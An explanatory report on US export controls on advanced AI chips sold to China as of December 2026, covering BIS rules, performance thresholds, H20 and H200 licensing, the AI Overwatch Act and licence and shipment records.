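# US chip export controls on China and whether they weakened, as of December 2026

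## How the controls work and what it would mean for them to weaken

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence chips and the machines used to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these export controls, and it widened them in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 and 2026, under the second Trump administration, BIS loosened some of the rules and tightened others, so it is unclear whether the controls now constrain China less than they did when the Biden administration ended in January 2025. The answer depends partly on what counts as weakening, and deciding that requires some knowledge of the chips, the agencies and the calculations in the rules.

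### AI chips and the reasons for controlling them

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip originally made for video games, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that AI work consists mainly of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small cores can do many of them at the same time.

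Training a model means running such calculations over a huge body of data and adjusting the model a little each time. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less arithmetic per request, but a popular service handles many requests. One chip is too slow and has too little memory for the largest models, so developers wire thousands together in data centres. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that AI's demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months, but they find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in calculations on 16-bit numbers doubles only every 1.43 years. At those rates, demand grows by a factor of 2.3 to 4 in a year and chip speed by about 1.6, so a developer who wants to keep pace needs roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times as many chips each year.

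The official reasons for the controls are military. The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial technology also serves the armed forces. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the bureau named weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance as concerns, and argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of all of them. For example, faster chips help AI to model nuclear explosions, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress.

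The controls also have a broader aim. GAO recounts that in September 2022 the National Security Advisor described a change of strategy, from staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors to keeping as large a lead as possible. By November 2026 the official language also included a commercial goal. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology while keeping sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. Someone who wants Chinese companies to depend on American chips may count a sale to China as a success. The word "weaken" makes sense relative to the 2022 aim, by which the same sale loosens the controls.

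### Agencies, licences and the reach of the rules

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The regulations list controlled items by number, and advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. Exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain destinations, but listing alone does not ban the export. Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments review applications, and BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the matter to the President. If the departments disagree, the case can go through a series of committees and ultimately to the President.

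The rules also set how reviewers treat a licence application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a special reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on stated conditions, with no presumption against it. The same licence requirement can therefore stop nearly all trade or allow a good deal of it.

Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names companies and bodies to which exporters may not send listed goods without a licence. A committee from the same four departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that a listing applies only to particular parts of a firm and to named subsidiaries, so an unlisted company can buy what a listed one cannot, and that some Chinese firms have reorganised themselves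 accordingly.

Most of the chips at issue never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs them in California and factories in Taiwan make them. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad can need a US licence if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it was made by a plant or major equipment that is itself such a product. American technology is so common in advanced chip factories that the rule covers much of the world's output. BIS used a version of the rule in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, and has since applied it to whole categories of chips and chipmaking equipment.

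### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The definition, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Manufacturers' datasheets already count this way, so in practice TPP is the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the size of the numbers involved. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.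 If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest counts.

Many AI chips can skip some of the work when at least two of every four numbers are zero, a feature known as sparsity, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed. The legal TPP figure uses the speed without sparsity, called the dense rate. Nvidia lists its H100, in the version for large servers, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. According to a footnote in an earlier H100 datasheet from Nvidia (2024), the dense rate is half that, for a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. For the newer B200, Lenovo Press gives a dense rate of 4,500 trillion at 8 bits, for a TPP of 36,000. Nvidia's specifications for a server with eight B200s give the same TPP: 72,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, or 9,000 trillion per chip, times 4. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28%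 Lower Performance* puts the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | H100-equivalents, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.27 |

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer combine many small, efficient chips that each fall under it, so BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuitry in square millimetres. A data-centre chip falls in the stricter category, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The less strict category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from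 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not meant for data centres, such as gaming chips, fall in neither category unless their TPP is at least 4,800.

The H20 shows how close to these limits a chip can be designed. Its performance score is 32 points below 2,400. To also keep its density under 3.2, it needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon, so Nvidia had to use a large chip and leave much of its potential unused. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* described the H20 as right at the limits for both performance and density, and calculated that it would be over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running large language models.

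A chip with 15 per cent of the H100's TPP can do this because its memory is faster, and TPP does not take memory into account. A language model has to read its stored parameters again to produce each new word, and how fast it reads them often matters more than how fast it does the arithmetic. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Both chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor.

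The H100-equivalent, the unit researchers usually use to add up different chips, has the same limitation. It converts a stock of AI chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. Measured by TPP, 100,000 H20s come to about 15,000 H100-equivalents and 100,000 B200s to about 227,000. The unit is a reasonable guide to how much training a stock of chips could support, but it can badly understate how much inference chips like the H20 could support.

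### The rules of 2022 to 2024 and the January 2025 baseline

The October 2022 rule created controls on advanced AI chips, goods for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for advanced chip factories. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping with certain advanced chip production in China. *Where the Chips Fall*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the design as a sequence in which BIS blocked the chips, then the tools for making chips, then the components for making the tools.

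Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified chips that fell below the 2022 limits. In October 2023 BIS based the test on TPP and performance density instead, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, since chips could reach China through them. The requirement now also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it received the chips. Licence applications for China faced a presumption of denial. Nvidia then responded with the H20.

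The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) dealt with memory and chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists a country-wide control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the first of the rule's main actions. AI chips need HBM to get data fast enough. BIS also restricted more types of chipmaking equipment, applied the foreign direct product rule more widely so that the controls covered South Korean firms operating in China, and added 140 Chinese entities to the Entity List.

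Any weakening has to be measured against the January 2025 baseline. At that point, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy an H100 or anything better, and could expect to be refused. It could buy H20s without a licence. It could not readily import HBM on its own, though H20s came with HBM inside them. Lawyers still disagree about whether the rules then in force covered remote access, in which a company rents chips in another country's data centre and uses them over a network. The baseline includes how the rules worked in practice as well as their text, so whatever smuggling was going on in January 2025 is part of it.

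On 15 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The rule set up a worldwide licensing system that exempted close allies, capped computing power for most other countries, and applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and others. In May 2025, before the main requirements took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce them. BIS removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Ending the rule loosened the regulations as written in January 2025, but it is much less clear that it loosened the controls companies had experienced, so a fair comparison has to treat the two separately.

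### Four things that can weaken separately

The written rule is the easiest to check. It consists of the thresholds, the list of countries, the Entity List and the review policy, and each can change independently. In January 2026, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporters still needed a licence and the definition of TPP stayed the same.

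Licensing practice is how officials handle license applications. They can approve an application, refuse it, attach conditions or leave it undecided, and the regulations may not reflect any of this.

Enforcement means finding and punishing violations, above all diversion, in which a chip sold to a permitted buyer or country is passed on to a forbidden one. BIS shares this work with the departments of Justice and Homeland Security. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls depend on abilities they do not supply: checking who uses a chip after its sale, noticing when it passes through a third country, and preventing a forbidden user from renting the same computing power elsewhere. If those abilities are poor, even a strict rule may stop few exporters other than the honest ones.

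The last is effect, meaning the computing power that China can use. It depends on all of the above and on many factors outside American control, such as the output of Chinese factories.

Two of these moved in opposite directions for the H20 in 2025. In January Nvidia could ship the chip to China freely. In the spring the government tightened the requirement by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence. In August, the Congressional Research Service reports, BIS approved the H20 for sale in China, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. That approval loosened licensing compared with April, but the controls were still stricter than in January, because Nvidia now had to apply for a licence and give up a share of the proceeds to sell the same chip.

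A single rule can also loosen some controls and tighten others. The November 2026 rule that removed the Diffusion Rule also created a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, wherever they are located.

Written rules can tighten without a change of wording, because the best chips improve while the thresholds stay fixed. The most powerful chip under the 2,400 TPP threshold has about 15 per cent of an H100's TPP and less than 7 per cent of a B200's. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the rule changes cut the performance advantage of the best chips over those that restricted countries may buy from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios are consistent with comparing a top chip with a TPP of about 56,000 first to the H20 and then to a chip with the H100's processing power. The estimate is a good measure of how far the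 written limit moved, but it compares individual chips and doesn't measure how much computing power China gained, which depends on whether the permitted chips are delivered.

### Why effect needs a counterfactual

The effect of the controls is the difference between the computing power China has and what it would have had under different rules. Growth in China's computing power is not enough to measure that effect, because computing power has grown almost everywhere.

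The same growth in China's computing power could mean that the controls constrain China less or more, depending on how much it would have had without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China had 100 units of computing power in January 2025 and would have had 200 without controls, so it had 50 per cent of what it could have had. Suppose it has 300 by December 2026. If it would have had 500 without controls, its share has risen to 60 per cent and the controls constrain it less. If it would have had 1,000, its share has fallen to 30 per cent and they constrain it more.

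Nobody can observe the 500 or the 1,000, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how much Chinese companies would have spent and how many chips Nvidia could have sold them when customers elsewhere wanted more than it could make. It also has to account for Chinese chips that exist partly because of the controls. The Congressional Research Service notes the argument that restrictions encourage China to build its own industry, but also that China was already pursuing self-reliance. If the restrictions did speed up Huawei's production, then without them China would have more Nvidia chips but fewer from Huawei, and the controls reduced its total supply by less than the number of missing Nvidia chips would suggest.

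The total effect of the controls is the difference between how China is doing and how it would be doing without them. The effect of the changes since January 2025 is the difference between how China is doing and how it would be doing if that month's rules and practice were still in place in December 2026. The two comparisons can give different answers. If BIS had changed nothing, the H20 would have fallen further behind the best American chips each year, and the total constraint would probably have grown. A later decision to sell China a better chip could undo part of that growth and still leave China further behind where it would be without controls than it was in January 2025.

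## The written rules on selling AI chips to China

The US government began changing the rules on chip sales to China within three months of the January 2025 baseline, and it was still changing them in November 2026. The table lists the main changes in order and compares each with the baseline.

| Date | Change | Compared with January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
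| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser on paper, little different in practice |
| July–August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Tighter, though looser than in April |
| September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List limits to companies that listed ones at least half own | Tighter |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule | The same |
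| January 2026 | BIS opens case-by-case review to the H200 and similar chips | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS removes most of the Diffusion Rule | Looser on paper |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale | Tighter |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule would have had little effect on direct sales to China, because reviewers already applied a presumption of denial to powerful chips going there. It would have capped the computing power that most other countries could import, which would have limited the stock of chips that smugglers could divert or that Chinese companies could rent. The rule also put controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

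Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before that deadline, BIS gave up enforcing it and promised a replacement, amid protests from industry and partner governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and the firm says it was unclear during that time whether the parts that only restated older BIS guidance still applied.

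A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 settled the matter. BIS used it to delete the entry for model weights and several licence exceptions, and to restore the older list of countries to which exports need a licence, with five additions. BIS kept the worldwide scope that the Diffusion Rule had given to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so an advanced chip made in Taiwan falls under US jurisdiction wherever it is first sold, even if exports to that country need no licence.

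This helped data-centre builders in the countries that the rule would have capped, but not companies selling chips directly to China. Whether China also gained depends on who the builders' customers are.

### The H20 licence requirement and its reversal

The H20 dispute took place almost entirely outside the published regulations. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. In an April 2025 securities filing, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence to export the H20 to China, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged and used the letter to restrict the H20 because of its fast memory.

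In July 2025 Nvidia said that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In August the government asked for 15 per cent of the proceeds in return. When Nvidia reported its results at the end of that month, the government had published no regulation setting out the payment. The payment was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of BIS's powers, forbids fees for processing a licence application.

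### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities, so exporters had to find out who owned their customers.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, their governments reached a trade truce, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. Shortly before the year ran out, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce. China made a matching concession. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls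 on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own controls on 16 American organisations by two months from 10 November 2026, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks.

As of December 2026, the affiliates rule is in the regulations but is not in effect. It will take effect again in January 2027 unless BIS acts again. The latest extension was for two months, after an earlier one of a year, and it keeps the rule available as leverage in the talks.

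The suspension matters less for the most powerful AI chips than for goods that an unlisted Chinese company can buy without a licence. Every buyer in China needs a licence for those chips, whether or not it is listed.

### What the January 2026 rule changed

The largest loosening began on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the United States was to receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, a payment Trump called a tariff. BIS put the policy into the regulations on 15 January 2026 without first asking for public comments, as the 2018 act allows.

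Exports still require a licence, but a defined group of them no longer faces a presumption of denial. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, counting high-bandwidth memory and any other memory it reads directly. The shipment must leave from the United States, and the user must be in China or Macau.

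Nvidia lists the H200 with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but faster memory. AMD lists the MI325X at 2,614.9 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,919.

| Chip | TPP | Share of the TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Share of the bandwidth limit | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 75% | 3,350 | 52% | Yes |
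| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 171% | 8,000 | 123% | No |

The MI325X falls 81 points below the first limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose that number with the chip in mind. The B200 exceeds both limits and still faces a presumption of denial.

The H20 was the best Nvidia chip a Chinese buyer could get without a licence in January 2025. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, so it is a much bigger improvement for training models than for running them.

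The new limits do not include performance density. Exporters must report how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, but BIS set no ceiling on that speed. The rule relies on a quantity cap to limit how much computing power a buyer can assemble.

### The cap and the supply conditions

For each product, the regulation caps the total TPP exported to China and Macau at half the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's first commercial shipment there until the date of the application. The rule's preamble describes the cap as 50 per cent of the product shipped to customers in the United States. The limit is the same either way, because every unit of a product has the same TPP.

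If American customers had received a hypothetical one million H200s, exporters could send 500,000 to China. Those chips would have a combined TPP of 7.9 billion, equal to that of about 220,000 B200s.

Because the cap is cumulative, it allows the most sales to China for a chip that has sold well in America for years. Once American customers move on to newer chips, the allowance for the old one nearly stops growing. A chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero, which rules out a successor to the H20 under this policy. But the cap applies to each product separately, so the H100, the H200 and the MI325X each have their own allowance, and the rule doesn't limit the total.

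Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times, and will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that would have given American buyers priority in buying advanced chips. Banks said the January rule adopted the bill's core principles, in a statement in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

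A strict reading of the supply conditions could block almost every sale, because when customers want more chips than factories can make, any production capacity used for China could have served an American customer. The rule lets officials decide how strictly to read these conditions, so one administration could approve a sale that another would reject.

### Laboratory tests, the tariff and customer checks

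Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch. Under this policy, a chip made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States and pass the test before it can go to China.

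Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect its 25 per cent. On 14 January 2026 Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of a narrow group of advanced chips, including the H200 and MI325X, and exempted chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses. Chips bound for China are not exempt, so the importer owes the tariff when they arrive from Taiwan. Because the tariff is a tax on imports, it avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on export taxes that had raised doubts about the H20 payment.

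The remaining conditions concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It must also describe the site's physical security and pass on the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers.

If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The buyer may not give the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application unless BIS agrees. BIS reviews an application under the presumption of denial if it includes neither the certification nor a commitment to supply it before export.

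The suspension of the affiliates rule weakens one of these checks. An exporter must certify that no party to the sale is subject to the Entity List, but during the suspension, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically subject to it. Officials can still refuse the licence if they notice the connection.

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent that want the chips outside China. A Chinese cloud company can get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Singapore. If the aim is to monitor how customers use the chips, this looks backwards, since American officials would probably find it easier to inspect a building in Singapore than one in Shanghai.

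BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 additional licence applications a year. A single licence can cover many chips, so that figure doesn't show how many chips would be sold. Nvidia later stopped selling licensed H200s to China, for reasons not found in the text of the rule.

### The arguments over selling the H200

The government justifies the rule partly on security grounds. In the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites the benefits of American leadership in AI and presents the conditions as a way to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not overtake those of the United States or use up US supply. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) adds a commercial argument. In it, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, says that controls should change as technology does and that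 H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who buy Nvidia chips keep writing software for them, while Huawei loses customers it needs to improve its own chips.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, holds that American chips must never power AI systems that support China's military and intelligence services. Defenders of the rule can answer that it already excludes military users and makes exporters certify this, but the critics have the better argument on this point. Most of what the exporter certifies about users comes from the Chinese buyer, and the laboratory finishes its work before the chip leaves America. If civilian technology in China still reaches the armed forces, as BIS argued in 2022, a certificate that the buyer is a civilian company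 gives limited assurance that the military won't benefit.

The two sides also disagree about how much the H200 adds to China's computing power. Supporters can point out that it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and has only 44 per cent of the B200's TPP. Critics can reply that a buyer can make up the difference with more H200s, though they would need more electricity and networking.

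The effect of H200 sales depends on what Chinese companies would otherwise use. If Huawei could supply enough chips of similar quality, each H200 would mostly replace a Huawei chip, and Nvidia would gain a sale with little effect on the American lead. If Huawei is short of chips, each H200 adds to China's total. BIS included no estimate of Chinese production in the rule, so the rule does not show which case applies.

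### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025, within two weeks of the H200 decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025), the draft covered every processor at least as capable as the H20.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. Congress would then have 30 days to review the sale and could block it with a joint resolution of disapproval. FDD Action compares this to the process that has applied to arms sales since 1976. Tom's Hardware's *Congress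 wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that the bill would also cancel licences BIS had already granted and impose a temporary blanket denial until the administration submitted a new national security strategy.

The power to block a licence is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 Trump vetoed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. Congress would be in the same position if it objected to a chip sale that the president wanted. The 30-day notice would still have some value, since members of Congress would learn of each proposed licence before BIS issued it.

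A Senate version followed on 30 April 2026, and AIP's *AI OVERWATCH Act of 2026* (2026) lists two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. The version Banks promoted in July was friendlier to the administration. According to his statement in WBIW, it would write the January rule's approach into law. It would ban exports of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Before licensing a sale of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not undermine American supply or give unauthorised users remote access. The department would also have to license each of these exports individually.

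Both sponsors tried to attach their bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Mast offered his in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and Banks got his into the Senate's bill. China objected to the plan in July, and Chow (2026) described the move as a new escalation in the technology rivalry in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

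Nvidia had defeated a similar attempt in 2025, when it lobbied with White House backing to have the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill and now claimed to support it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

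Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the last obstacle in Congress the same day by agreeing to add the Overwatch Act and two other bills, one on tracking chips and one on chipmaking equipment, to the defence package. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as his first sign of support for the bills. According to Faisal, the compromise would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and address Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Faisal does not mention cancelling existing licences, the harshest part of Mast's original bill.

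The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), Bloomberg reported that it contained all three chip bills and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) lists the remaining steps in Congress as the House Rules Committee on 9 December and a final vote in each chamber. The president must then sign the bill, so on 9 December the Overwatch Act was close to becoming law but not yet in force.

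If the ban becomes law in this form, it would prevent BIS from loosening its policy on Blackwell chips for 18 months. BIS loosened its H200 policy in January 2026 with a rule that took effect on publication. The ban would not change Nvidia's prospects of getting a license to sell the B200 to China, since BIS already presumes a refusal. BIS could still license the H200, with a month's wait for Congress, so the written rule for that chip would remain looser than it was in January 2025.

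## Licence and sales records: what was approved, shipped and refused

By late October 2026, China had received less American computing power under the looser sales rule than it had from H20 sales before April 2025. BIS had approved exports of nearly 880,000 chips, but Nvidia's sales figures imply that it delivered at most 135,000 H200s. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them. The Chinese government was limiting imports during those months, which probably explains more of the shortfall than American policy does.

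### H20 sales before April 2025

Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 licence requirement, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. An H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's total processing performance, so that comes to about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. Their combined memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference, equalled that of about 1.75 million H100s.

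The US government agreed to license the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip and sales did not resume, according to Epoch AI. From that summer on, sellers needed permission from both governments.

### What BIS approved

US law keeps export licence applications confidential, so for most of 2026 the public knew about H200 licences only from leaks and a few remarks by officials. Reuters reported in May that BIS had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy the chip, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but that Nvidia had not yet delivered any. In July it added three more buyers of Nvidia or AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms manufacturer ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

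On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under the Export Control Reform Act to publish some of the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the act's history. The main document, a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026, covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X from December 2025. By 11 May companies had asked to export 3,444,160 of these chips to China and BIS had approved 879,868, or 26 per cent, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The approvals covered 21 applications, averaging about 42,000 chips each.

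Mark (2026), in *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China*, puts the number of H200s at 579,868, which leaves exactly 300,000 for the MI325X. An MI325X has about a third more TPP than an H100, so the two together come to about 976,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times the computing power of all the H20s China had bought by April 2025.

The committee named four of the buyers. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military, though some approved buyers were added only after BIS had cleared their licences. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List and does not by itself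 stop a company from buying chips.

BIS's refusals are harder to determine. According to the summary, about 2.6 million chips had been requested but not approved by 11 May, and these could include refusals, applications still under review and requests that officials had reduced. Tencent's case suggests that officials reduced some requests. On 19 December 2025, almost four weeks before the January rule took effect, Nvidia applied to send the company 445,000 H200s, about three times the number BIS had approved for it by May.

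The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, case-by-case review was looser in practice than the conditions in the rule suggest. But a 26 per cent approval rate is some evidence that BIS did not approve whatever Nvidia and AMD asked for.

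### How much the cap would permit

The January rule capped China's H200 purchases at half the American shipments. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a February 2026 memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (Tang and Tran 2026), cites an estimate that this cap would let China buy just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

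That estimate implies that American customers had received, or soon would receive, nearly 2 million H200s. On the same basis, the 579,868 H200s that BIS had approved by May used up almost 60 per cent of the allowance. For the 300,000 approved MI325Xs to fit under the cap, AMD must have shipped at least 600,000 to customers in the United States by the time it applied.

Under the cap, exporting the 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have required American sales of about 6.9 million H200s and MI325Xs. The cap was therefore probably below what Nvidia and AMD hoped to sell to China, but far above what they delivered.

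### What Nvidia shipped

The approvals the committee released are labelled "Approved, not shipped", which was their status in May. On 14 July Kessler told the committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China. His statement also covered Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the figure on a 17 November call and said the company was no longer shipping these products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre processor sales to China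 in its forecast for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

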